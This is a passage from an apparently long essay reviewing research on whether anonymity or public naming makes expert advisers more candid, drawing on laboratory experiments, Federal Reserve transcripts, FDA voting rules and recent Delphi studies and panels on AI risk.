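People can write at length without revealing what they think, so word counts don't measure candour. Hiltz, Turoff and Johnson (1989), in *Experiments in group decision making, 3*, came closer by studying managers at a large, conservative company who had to go on working together. The managers discussed choice dilemmas by computer, some groups under real names and others under pen names. In a choice dilemma, a group decides how likely a risky option must be to succeed before they would recommend it.

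The researchers expected pen names to make people less inhibited, but they saw little uninhibited behaviour in either condition. Groups with pen names tended to participate more, share the discussion more equally and disagree less about the final choice, though none of these differences was statistically significant. These groups did make significantly more conservative choices.

Hiltz and colleagues suggested deindividuation as an explanation, by which they meant that people who lose their individual identity in a group become more likely to follow its norms. In this company, the norm was caution. If so, anonymity can increase conformity, whereas Moore expected conformity to come from connecting remarks to real people. Both mechanisms can exist, since colleagues can reward or punish people they can identify, while people who are anonymous may have no identity left except their membership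 of the group.

The result also has a more favourable interpretation. Perhaps the managers had been cautious all along and felt obliged to look bold when colleagues could see their names, in which case the pen names made them more candid. Both interpretations predict more conservative decisions, so a group's final choice cannot show which is right.

In November 2013, Strandberg and Berg ran an online experiment with 50 participants in Finland to study the tone and quality of discussion. They varied whether participants could identify one another and whether everyone wrote at the same time or whenever they chose. Being identifiable had only a weak influence on the quality of discussion. Letting people write whenever they chose had the clearest positive effect.

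With about 25 people on each side of a comparison, a simple test will reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for social research. People in the same discussion also influence one another, so the effective sample was probably smaller. Strandberg and Berg's experiment therefore cannot rule out a moderate effect of names. Their finding about timing also matters for comparisons between formats. Delphi studies and Polis conversations usually let people answer when they like, while meetings do not, so anyone who compares them may credit anonymity with a benefit that comes from having time to think.

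The broadest review is Asenbaum's *Anonymity in Deliberative Spaces on the Internet*, a conference paper for the European Consortium for Political Research. It covers more than 60 empirical studies, most of them experiments, and uses qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of conditions that go together with an outcome. Asenbaum found that online anonymity allows a greater diversity of views and lets people change their minds without losing face. But disagreement was often uncivil and hurtful, and anonymity appeared to strengthen conformity, as participants blended in and followed group leaders.

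One possible explanation for why anonymity can increase both diversity and conformity is that it makes people care less about their personal reputation and rely more on whatever norms the group has. This fits the experiment with managers. It would lead colleagues with a strong shared culture to agree politely, and could lead strangers with no common rules to voice unusual opinions and insults. If this is right, a convener who recruits an AI panel mostly from one company or research community should not expect pen names to bring out much dissent. The mix of people and the rules of discussion would matter at least as much as anonymity.

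### Expecting to justify oneself

In other experiments, researchers manipulate accountability directly by telling some participants that they will have to explain their judgements to someone. They then compare how carefully those participants and the others think. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this large literature to establish when accountability reduces errors in judgement, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse.

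In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they do not know, and when they do not feel under pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

These conditions make sense if people generally avoid unnecessary mental effort. People who know what their audience thinks can save effort by adopting the same position, while those who don't know have to imagine objections from several points of view, which makes them examine their own reasoning. Examining it is harder once they have committed to a position, because accepting an objection then means admitting a mistake.

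Publishing names will often create the unhelpful kind of accountability. An expert on a government's AI panel may know what the minister favours, and a company's employee knows what the employer favours. A Delphi convener who attaches names after the first round asks panellists to defend estimates they have already given. It would be better to tell panellists, before they answer, that they will have to explain their reasoning to readers with varied opinions. Lasting pseudonyms would let them do this without publishing their names.

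Professionals who answer to particular constituencies may respond differently from laboratory volunteers. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of accountability among managers, placed account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could encourage them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, instead of the most accurate information. Members of AI panels who come from companies, unions or campaign groups are in a similar position, and a public record would let those organisations check what their members said.

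*How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?* found that people describe themselves less flatteringly when others can identify them and they expect to have to defend the description. In the experiment, this happened because they focused more on their own weaknesses. A convener who asks experts to rate their own knowledge, perhaps to give some answers more weight, might therefore get more modest ratings if the experts had to defend them.

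### Publishing votes and discussions

*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* reports the most direct laboratory test of whether a committee decides better in public. The experimenters gave each member private information, so they could compare what members knew with what they told one another. This measures candour much better than counting the opinions someone expresses.

In the underlying model, two members decide whether to replace the status quo with a reform, which passes only if both vote for it. The reform is the right choice half the time, and each member receives a private signal about whether it is right. An able member's signal is always correct, while a less able member's signal is correct with probability $\sigma > 1/2$. Each member is able with probability $q$. Members know their own ability, and each wants an outside observer, who eventually learns the right answer,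 to believe that they are able.

Fehrler and Hughes compared three rules for what an observer sees. Under secrecy, the observer sees only the decision. Under mild transparency, the observer also sees how each member voted. Under full transparency, the observer sees the votes and the discussion.

Secrecy gives both members the same reputation, since the observer cannot tell them apart. Each therefore gains by admitting when a signal is unreliable, and the pair can follow whichever signal is better. They go wrong only if both are less able, which leads to a wrong decision with probability

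$$(1-q)^2(1-\sigma)$$

Under full transparency, nobody wants to admit to being less able. Members also refuse to change their minds between the discussion and the vote, because an able member would never need to. A less able member who hears a conflicting view may realise that their own signal is probably wrong and still vote for it. Good reforms now pass only if both signals are correct, so the committee rejects a good reform with probability

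$$1-\left(q+(1-q)\sigma\right)^2$$

It adopts a bad reform only if both members are less able and both signals are wrong, which has probability $(1-q)^2(1-\sigma)^2$.

For example, if half of all members are able and less able members' signals are right 60% of the time, the committee makes the wrong decision 10% of the time under secrecy, whether the reform is good or bad. Under full transparency, it rejects 36% of good reforms and adopts 4% of bad ones, for an overall error rate of 20%, twice the rate under secrecy. But it adopts fewer bad reforms, so transparency might suit a government that would much rather miss a good reform than adopt a bad one. In Levy's model, by contrast, secrecy favours the status quo.

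In the laboratory, committees made more wrong decisions under full transparency than under secrecy. Participants were more truthful in open discussion than the model predicted, perhaps because some disliked lying, but truthfulness still varied greatly between the rules.

Under mild transparency, where discussion was private but votes were published, error rates were very similar to those under full transparency. Theory had led Fehrler and Hughes to expect mild transparency to work as well as complete secrecy. The result is a warning for conveners who hope to combine candour and accountability in this way, because members may still vote to protect their reputations even if nobody outside hears what they said.

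### From the laboratory to AI policy

Naming participants had little effect in the experiments with American pupils and Finnish volunteers, few of whom had much to lose. It had a larger effect in the committee experiment, where members' rewards depended on appearing competent. The higher stakes are a plausible explanation, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. If it is correct, low-stakes experiments will understate how strongly being named affects advisers who risk reprisals, a risk that no experimenter could ethically recreate.

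Questions about AI policy also differ from those in accuracy experiments. When students estimate the elderly population in 2000, there is a known answer, and everyone in the group draws on much the same general knowledge. A panel on AI policy may have to judge whether a safety test will work on systems that nobody has built, or how much risk a society should accept. On questions of value like the second, there may be no error to measure. The panel's members often know different things, so they have more to gain from exchanging reasons, but they may also have more cause to withhold information.

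Findings about how groups work probably transfer more easily than average error rates. The first speaker's advantage, for example, does not depend on the subject of the discussion, and there is little reason to expect it to weaken when the speaker is a famous professor. But experiments with four or seven people cannot show how status works in a Polis conversation among thousands, where hardly anyone reads more than a fraction of the statements.

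A convincing test of anonymity in Delphi would use real experts and give every panel the same questions, rounds and feedback, but attach names to answers in half of the panels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between named and anonymous panels, a researcher would need about 64 panels of each kind. With 12 experts per panel, the study would need more than 1,500 people.

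A test of candour alone, in which a random half of the experts answer under their own names, could be much smaller. About 128 experts would be enough to detect a difference of the same relative size, because each person's answer counts separately. The main difficulty would be that the experts with most to lose might refuse to answer once they learned that their names would appear, in which case the experiment would miss the people whose candour depends most on anonymity. The convener would have to report how many people withdrew from each half, and treat a higher rate among the named experts as a finding in itself.

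## What happened when real institutions changed their naming rules

Unlike most laboratory volunteers, central bankers and drug reviewers have careers at stake. Several institutions have changed how much outsiders or colleagues can learn about who said what, while mostly the same people kept doing the same work. These changes weren't assigned at random, so researchers have to separate the effect of each new rule from the effects of anything else that changed around the same time.

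### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Its 19 members, seven governors in Washington and twelve presidents of regional reserve banks, meet about eight times a year. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay, and later decided to do the same for all future meetings. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

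Members had therefore spent years talking without knowing that a record was being kept, which lets researchers compare private speech with public speech. The formal votes are much less useful because they hide most of the disagreement. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, found that between 1970 and 2008 members' spoken recommendations differed from the final decision 22% of the time, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents. The US Supreme Court had a similar gap in the late 1800s, when the dissent rate was 40% in internal conference votes and 9% in official decisions, according to figures cited by Meade (2005).

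Meade read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposal in discussion. Meade and Stasavage used such data from 72 meetings in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) and found that members voiced less disagreement with the chair once they knew outsiders would read their words. A 2004 working paper with the same title reported that the change affected opinions on both current interest rates and the "bias" for future policy.

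A fall in average dissent could have other causes, such as a calmer economy with less to argue about. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, therefore compared newcomers with veterans, both before and after the change. They reasoned that publication should affect newcomers more because they still have reputations to build. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influences all members equally at a given meeting. They studied the four years before the change and the four years after it, and included only the 19 members in office when it happened.

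They also separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members present their reading of the economy, usually prepared in advance. In the second, Greenspan states the policy he wants, and the others respond. The table gives the percentage changes after October 1993, and a dash marks a change that was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The last two columns compare a newcomer with a colleague who had 20 more years of Fed experience.

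| What researchers counted | All members, economy | All members, policy | Newcomer's extra change, economy | Newcomer's extra change, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | – | +30% | – | – |
| Separate statements | – | −16% | – | −34% |
| Questions | – | −29% | – | −52% |
| Numbers quoted | +53% | +45% | +48% | +78% |

Policy discussions became more like a series of prepared speeches. Newcomers, in particular, quoted more figures but asked fewer questions and interrupted less. They raised a wider range of subjects when discussing the economy and a narrower range when discussing policy. Hansen and colleagues estimate that newcomers also became about 3 percentage points more likely, relative to veterans, to go along with Greenspan's proposal.

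As a check, Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis with an invented date, October 1990. Newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose almost as much after that date (47.5%) as after the real one, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. In the policy discussion, their use of numbers fell, if anything, so the increase there after the real date is better evidence of extra preparation. The result on agreement with Greenspan is fragile. It relies on a statistical prediction from the topics each member discussed, and it was no longer significant when the researchers sorted the vocabulary into 70 topics instead of 40. They found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans when they used the hand-coded record of dissent.

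Other things also changed at about the same time. The Clinton administration appointed governors with more academic backgrounds. The Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interjections. In February 1994 it also issued its first public statement after a meeting (Rugaber 2026, *Warsh's gamble*). Comparing newcomers with veterans removes the influence of these changes only if they affected both groups alike.

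Some disagreement may have moved out of the meeting room, as Swank and colleagues' model predicts. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues doubt that such visits explain their results, which became stronger when they left the governors out. But the visits could help explain why Iaryczower and colleagues found that disagreement fell more among governors than among bank presidents after the change. It fell by about 10 percentage points among governors, from an average of 29%, and by about 4 points among bank presidents. They counted a member as disagreeing if the member wanted an interest rate at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the chair's.

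### Whether the committee's advice improved

Less dissent is a loss only if the missing dissent was informative. Hansen and colleagues addressed this by measuring influence, or how closely the topics a member raised matched those that colleagues raised later. Newcomers' influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 1.6% to 12.4%, depending on the measure of similarity. The researchers concluded that better preparation had outweighed conformity, but did not claim that monetary policy had improved. However, a newcomer who had merely learned to anticipate Greenspan's interests would also appear more influential by this measure.

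Iaryczower and colleagues tried to judge the recommendations themselves, using 347 meetings and 102 members. In their model, members want the right policy but also want outsiders to think them competent and unbiased. They estimated that members recommended the right policy more often under publication than under secrecy during recessions, but less often during booms. Publication did better overall if both kinds of mistake count equally.

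The main reason was that members suppressed their own leanings, such as a standing preference for higher rates, to look more like impartial experts. If that is right, some of the dissent that disappeared after 1993 reflected bias rather than knowledge. However, the right interest rates for those 347 meetings are unknown. The model estimates them partly from the pattern of recommendations, so the conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions about how experts behave.

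### Drug advisers who vote at the same moment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve particular drugs, though it does not have to follow their advice. Members used to vote one after another, so those who voted late knew how their colleagues had voted. In the late 2000s the FDA switched to simultaneous voting. After everyone has voted, the committee reads the names and votes into the public record and hears members' reasons. Both rules attach names to votes, but under the new one members vote without knowing how their colleagues voted.

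The purpose was to prevent herding, in which people follow earlier votes instead of their own judgement. This can happen even if nobody cares about reputation. Suppose that approval is the right answer half the time, and that each of 11 members independently reaches the right answer 70% of the time. If the first two vote yes, a third who privately favours no should vote yes as well, because two opinions outweigh one. Everyone after that should also vote yes, whatever their own view, so these votes add no information. If members reason this way, and follow their own view when the evidence is evenly balanced, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time, compared with about 8% if they all vote at once on their own views.

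This shows how herding can arise but doesn't establish how often it happened at the FDA. The committees discuss the evidence before voting, so members have usually heard many of one another's doubts by then. Herding is also hard to measure from the agency's records, because a plainly good drug will win a unanimous vote under either rule and the mix of drugs varies from year to year. Tighter limits on advisers' financial conflicts, introduced around the same time, may also have changed who sat on the committees.

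### News comments under three rules

Until December 2013, readers of the Huffington Post, an American news site, could comment under any name and easily switch to another. The site then required new users to verify their accounts through Facebook, but they could still display an invented name. In June 2014 it moved to Facebook's commenting system, which showed people's Facebook names. The three phases roughly match disposable names, lasting pseudonyms and real names, so they can be used to test Moore's case for lasting pseudonyms.

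For *Deliberation and Identity Rules* (2020), Moore, Fredheim and colleagues collected more than 45 million comments on more than 50,000 articles and scored them for "cognitive complexity". This index rises with long words and with words such as "because" and "perhaps", and falls with negations and expressions of certainty such as "absolutely". Earlier studies had found that it correlates strongly with how fully speakers justify their positions. It does not measure civility or whether a comment is correct.

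Average complexity rose by about 0.6 points in the pseudonymous phase and fell again in the last phase. Because the rise might have occurred only because trolls had left, the researchers also followed 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first change, and found that their scores rose by 0.24 points. Moore and colleagues think that changes in who took part explain little of the overall rise, but the gap between the two figures means that such changes could have contributed.

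The effect on individuals was small. The index combines ten standardised components. If these were uncorrelated, its standard deviation would be about 3.2 points, and a rise of 0.24 would be less than a tenth of that. For comparison, Moore and colleagues cite a difference of 0.32 between government and opposition speakers in the Swiss parliament.

The later fall is weaker evidence about the effect of real names than it first appears. The researchers could follow only 8,805 people through the second change, all of whom had already been using their Facebook avatar on the site. Many of them were probably recognisable before June 2014, so losing a pseudonym can hardly explain why their comments became simpler. Moore and colleagues suggest that the cause was a change of audience. Comments could now also appear on Facebook, where friends and relatives could see them, and people may argue less carefully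 there than with strangers who disagree with them. This explanation still fits Moore's theory that connectedness creates pressure to conform.

The number of active commenters also fell steeply over the period. Moore and colleagues count this partly as a success, because verification removed fake accounts and made it harder for banned users to return. The data do not show how many genuine readers also stopped commenting. The researchers also do not know whether the site changed its moderation between phases, which could have affected the comments as much as the naming rules did.

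### South Korea's real-name law

From 2007, South Korean law required large websites to verify people's identities before letting them post. The government later extended the rule to sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day. Users could still display a pseudonym to other readers, but the law made them traceable, in Moore's terms, because the site could identify them to the authorities.

The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in August 2012. It found no clear evidence that illegal posts had decreased, and observed that users had moved to foreign sites the rule didn't cover. But a court reviewing a restriction on speech expects the government to prove the benefit, so its finding is weaker evidence than a measurement showing no effect. Foreign social networks were also growing in many countries during those years, and some Korean users would have joined them anyway.

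To other readers, the Korean rule looked much like the Huffington Post's middle phase, but a Korean who wrote something unlawful risked prosecution, while a commenter on the American site risked losing an account. Verification also created large stores of personal data. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two Korean sites. Any convener that collects identities to keep fake accounts out of a consultation takes on the same risk.

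### When the names come out

The FDA changed only the order of events, and timing may help explain the Fed's results too. Newcomers became more cautious in the policy discussion, where Greenspan had already said what he wanted, and raised more subjects in the economic discussion, where he spoke little. Laboratory research on accountability would predict this, since people who know their audience's view tend to adopt it. Hansen and colleagues instead emphasise the contrast between prepared and spontaneous speech. The two discussions differed in both ways at every meeting, so the data cannot separate the effects.

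The Bank of England's rules treat free debate and prepared statements differently. Its rate-setting committee debates freely on one day and reads out prepared statements on the next. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, with an eight-year delay, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues support this design because publicity should improve prepared statements, and the second day has little spontaneous debate for it to inhibit. The design depends on members using the private day to argue. If they arrive with their statements already written, the published transcript may be the only real record of their thinking, and it will show few of the doubts they discarded.

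The Fed's own arrangements are again in dispute. Kevin Warsh, who reviewed the Bank of England's practice in 2014 and now chairs the Fed, has cut back its public communications. Hays reports in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes He Has* that Ellen Meade expects him to want more open debate inside meetings. Koroes (2026) reports in *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency* that Hetzel, a former Richmond Fed official, has called for earlier publication of transcripts to increase accountability. The 1993 change led members to speak differently even with a five-year delay, but it does not settle how long the delay should be. A shorter one would probably strengthen both effects, since more members would still be in office, or looking for their next post, when the transcripts appeared.

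A company engineer's remark about a current AI model would probably lose most of its commercial sensitivity within five years, which makes delayed publication a reasonable protection. But the government would have written its rules long before then, so the public would miss much of its chance to challenge the advice while it mattered.

### How closely these people resemble AI advisers

Unlike most AI advisers, Fed officials have power, long terms and research staff, so they had the means to prepare when publicity made preparation more valuable. An academic who spends a few afternoons on a government panel may instead respond to publicity by saying less or declining to join. The study of newcomers and veterans could not detect refusals to join, because it followed people who already held the job.

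The bank presidents are a closer parallel in one respect, because each comes from an organisation with its own interests. After 1993 their recommendations became more sensitive to unemployment in their home districts. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that larger differences between regions led to more policy errors when deliberations were on the record. Someone from an AI company or trade union may likewise stay closer to their organisation's position if colleagues there can read the transcript.

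FDA advisers are probably the closest match to expert panels on AI. They are part-time outsiders who give non-binding advice on specific questions, and some have had financial ties to the industry. An AI panel could easily copy their simultaneous voting, but it would usually have less evidence to consider. A drug committee receives trial results for the product it is reviewing, while a panel on licensing AI developers may have to rely on forecasts and analogies. Members who are unsure of their own judgement have more reason to follow others, so simultaneous voting may help them more than it helps drug reviewers.

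Online commenters resemble the volunteers who join open consultations, and can leave just as easily. They are a poor guide to how residents chosen by lottery would behave after a government had promised to consider their advice. For someone running an open consultation, losing participants may matter more than small changes in how people write. If potential participants are evenly split on a proposal, and a login requirement drives away 30% of supporters but only 10% of opponents, support among participants falls from 50% to about 44% without anyone changing their mind.

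## Anonymous studies and named panels of AI experts

The Federal Reserve changed its rules while most of the same people stayed in their jobs. Expert exercises on AI don't allow as clear a comparison, because each convener kept to one arrangement. But they show how conveners handle names and how much a reader can check afterwards.

### The 272-expert Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues, a team led from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed every round. The questionnaires covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

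Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. Between rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers, along with the unsigned reasons.

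The panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies add no new safeguards. The highest was 21.5%, give or take about five points, for dangerous capabilities. With "pragmatic" safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. Nobody estimated the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen, and adding these figures together wouldn't give it because the risks overlap.

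The study names many of its panellists but doesn't link them to their answers, so a reader can learn that a particular researcher took part, but not whether that person put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 50%. The paper has 188 authors, of whom five ran the research and many of the rest sat on the panel. It thanks another 54 panellists by name. Even if all 183 of the other authors were panellists, about 35 of the 272 panellists stayed anonymous.

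Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some panellists may work for organisations with a stake in AI policy. They argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limits how far individual interests can affect the results. This is right about one person acting alone. If a single expert reports a 100% chance of catastrophe instead of 10%, the average rises by 90 points divided by the number of raters. That is about 0.6 points for the risk with the most raters (163) and 2.6 points for environmental harm, which had only 34. Environmental harm came out at 12% with safeguards in place, so one extreme answer could have made the difference between a result above 10% and one below it.

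The argument fails when panellists share an interest. Suppose that a fraction $s$ of a panel of $n$ experts all overstate a risk by $d$ points. The average then moves by

$$\frac{(sn)\,d}{n}=sd$$

The size of a panel doesn't affect this bias in its average. If half the experts overstate a risk by 6 points and the rest are accurate, the average is 3 points too high whether the panel has 30 members or 3,000.

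These panellists plausibly shared an interest. All but three had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and people usually want their own field to look important, as Sackman complained of earlier Delphi panels. Some also nominated themselves through a public form. Of the 272 participants, 163 came through invitations or referrals by colleagues, the only two of the four recruitment routes that the researchers could track. Up to 109 therefore came through the public form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues accept that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

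Anonymity does little about this, because it only removes the reward for saying something one doesn't believe. Someone who has spent years studying AI-designed weapons may sincerely believe the weapons are very dangerous, perhaps because that belief drew them into the field or because of what they learned there. They would give the same answer whether or not they were named.

One result counts against the idea that specialists simply inflate their own subject. Only the 111 panellists who claimed expertise in overreliance on AI rated its severity, and it came 20th of 24. When the whole panel picked its top three concerns from the full list, overreliance came eighth. The two questions differ, so the comparison isn't a clean test, but we would expect specialists who inflated their subject to rank it higher than the whole panel did.

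A better test would compare the ratings of people who nominated themselves with those of people the researchers invited. Comparing ratings by type of employer would also help. The panel included 102 people from universities and 30 from companies that don't build the most advanced AI, so publishing averages for these groups wouldn't identify anyone. But only nine panellists worked for frontier AI companies, which do build it, and publishing their average would come close to exposing them.

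Printing names and affiliations has also let readers see a possible interest, since two of the authors work for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which paid for the study and reviewed its design. The researchers state that the bank did not influence the data or how they reported them, and two people could hardly have moved the averages.

### EU officials in a policy Delphi

Among people who work on AI policy, civil servants may have the most to lose from being named. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) recruited some for a policy Delphi on European AI rules, reported in *Governing rapid technological change*. In April 2024 they invited 203 people, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. Each round included five policymakers from the European Commission or Parliament.

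Participants did not know who else was answering, but the researchers knew who everyone was because they needed to see who had answered both times. They therefore described the survey as "not completely anonymous". An official who took part had to trust the researchers not to reveal it.

The paper labels each quotation with a respondent number, so readers can follow one person across several subjects. Respondent 25, for example, rejects industry self-regulation and also doubts that a large European AI company would serve citizens better than an American one. The number resembles the lasting pseudonym that Moore recommends, except that only readers benefit from it. The second questionnaire passed on only general findings from the first, so no other participant could challenge Respondent 25.

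Readers also can't tell a respondent's role from the number. Several respondents criticised the Commission for enforcing its own privacy law weakly, which would be a striking admission from a Commission official but routine from a campaigner. Ojanen and colleagues could have added "policymaker" or "academic" to each number, but with only five officials, coworkers might have recognised one of them.

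Few people from industry took part, even though the panel was anonymous and discussed their interests. There were two in the first round and one in the second. In the second round, 80% of respondents disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation. Ojanen and colleagues warn that the mix of respondents may have increased support for formal regulation.

The panel thought that new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance were highly desirable but much less likely to happen. In one question, 45% chose the lack of such mechanisms as one of the most important gaps in EU policy. Yet when respondents ranked priorities for AI governance, citizen participation came last. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that doubts about feasibility explain the low ranking. Respondents may also find it easy to approve of public participation when they don't have to put it ahead of other priorities.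 All these answers were equally anonymous, so the contrast comes from the questions. A convener who wants to know what experts really care about may learn more by making them choose between options than by keeping them anonymous.

### Forecasters paid for accuracy

An anonymous panellist can still face consequences for a careless answer if the convener scores the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this since June 2025 with a panel that answers questions about AI roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts, 60 "superforecasters" (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public completed at least one of the first three surveys.

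Murphy and colleagues report forecasts by group, such as economists or industry staff, and describe the experts by their employers, citations and honours. The Institute has to know who made each forecast because it pays panellists and gives prizes for accuracy. It also collects written reasons and is looking for ways to publish some of them while protecting privacy, which is difficult because a specialist's argument can reveal who wrote it.

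The prizes use scoring rules that reward honesty. One well-known rule, the Brier score, penalises a forecaster who reports probability $r$ by $(1-r)^2$ if the event happens and by $r^2$ if it does not. A forecaster who actually believes the probability is $p$ expects a penalty of

$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=(r-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the forecaster's report, so the best report is $r=p$. A forecaster who exaggerates to please an employer, or adjusts an answer to look respectable, expects to lose money.

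Paying for accuracy could also make named experts more candid. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a named expert moved a fifth of the way from a private estimate towards the respectable answer. If a prize doubled the penalty for misreporting, the expert would move only a ninth of the way. In practice, a prize is probably small compared with what a career is worth. The Institute pays experts a fixed $2,000 for a full year of surveys.

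Forecasts can be scored only when someone can establish the answer. For some of the most important questions, the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts to predict what the panel will conclude. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The Institute defined this roughly as AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at most non-physical work, at a reasonable cost. A panellist who expects the technology to arrive but thinks stubborn colleagues will deny it should therefore give a lower probability. This effect will be small if the evidence is obvious by then, and larger if people are still arguing over the definition.

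The Institute can check who declined to take part because it began with a list of experts. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of the people it invited but only 8% of respondents, so they were roughly 40% as likely to take part as other invitees. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that has devoted much attention to AI risk, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Relatively few company staff took part even though the Institute reports forecasts by group. Those who declined may have been too busy, or their employers' confidentiality rules may have discouraged them, and withholding names would not solve either problem.

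Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invitation list and found that their main results hardly changed. This offers limited reassurance, because reweighting reduced the share with ties to Effective Altruism from 28% to 12%, which can move an average by only 16% of the gap between that group and everyone else. If people with those ties gave forecasts 10 points higher than everyone else, the overall average would fall by 1.6 points.

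The convener also has connections. Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to the same movement, recommended a grant of $1,071,000 to create the panel, as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. Murphy and colleagues disclose this support. Their broad definition of affiliation includes funding ties, so it would probably cover the Institute's own staff. This doesn't suggest that anyone altered the results, but a convener chooses the questions, and scoring panellists doesn't make that choice neutral.

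Murphy and colleagues present the panel as free from the financial incentives that may distort what AI company leaders say in public. In 2025 those leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while most panellists expected slower progress. The panel's industry staff gave much the same forecasts as its academics, which fits the idea that people stop promoting their employer's product once nobody can see their answers. But only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for the five leading companies, and ordinary staff might disagree with their chief executives anyway.

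The panel may also have been too cautious about the near future. In the spring 2026 survey, experts forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, and with more than seven months of the year left, METR, which runs the test, had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at just over three hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

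A policymaker who ignores company leaders because they have money at stake might lose useful information, since the leaders' inside knowledge could outweigh their bias. Anonymity may have made the panel more candid, but its members could still be wrong.

Experts on the panel who answered in both 2025 and spring 2026 raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. Supporters of Delphi would credit anonymity for these changes, but there was no named panel for comparison.

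### Panels that publish their members

Official scientific bodies usually name their members but don't publish individual estimates, the reverse of a Delphi study. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which lists them with their affiliations. More than 30 governments, along with bodies such as the European Union and the United Nations, nominated members of its advisory panel. The report summarises research and doesn't recommend policies.

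The United Nations General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. After an open call, the Secretary-General proposes 40 members and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, and nominees must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff are not eligible. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026, over American objections.

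These rules let outsiders hold the panels to account. A journalist can look up each member's employer and funding, and a government can object to an appointment. In an anonymous study, readers have to rely on the convener to check participants' employers and funding and to exclude unsuitable people. Disclosure leaves a conflict of interest in place but lets readers decide how much to discount what a member says, provided they can tell which parts of the work that member influenced.

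Readers can find out who took part, but they usually can't tell who doubted a particular conclusion, because both bodies write joint reports. In the first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, Bengio acknowledged that the contributors still disagreed on questions large and small. The report describes where experts differ but generally does not name the contributors on each side. Visser and Swank's model of the united front suggests that members who worry about their reputations will want to keep individual doubts private.

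The anonymous studies describe disagreement much more precisely than a joint report that calls a question "contested". Murphy and colleagues asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. The researchers also calculated that differences between experts accounted for 51% of the variation across the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

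The same people can take part in both approaches. Stephen Casper, Jessica Newman and Kwan Yee Ng helped write both the 2025 International AI Safety Report and the Delphi paper. A named panel could poll its own members anonymously on the most disputed claims and print the spread of answers beside the agreed text. Members would still be publicly accountable for the report as a whole, and a dissenter would not have to choose between signing a false consensus and starting a public quarrel.

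Experts nominated by a government ministry may also hesitate to contradict it in a signed chapter, a pressure that anonymous polling would ease. Similarly, regional bank presidents at the Federal Reserve attended more to their own districts once transcripts became public. Serving "in a personal capacity" is meant to prevent this, but a member who wants a second term may still consider who will decide on it.

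### Signatures, surveys and insiders

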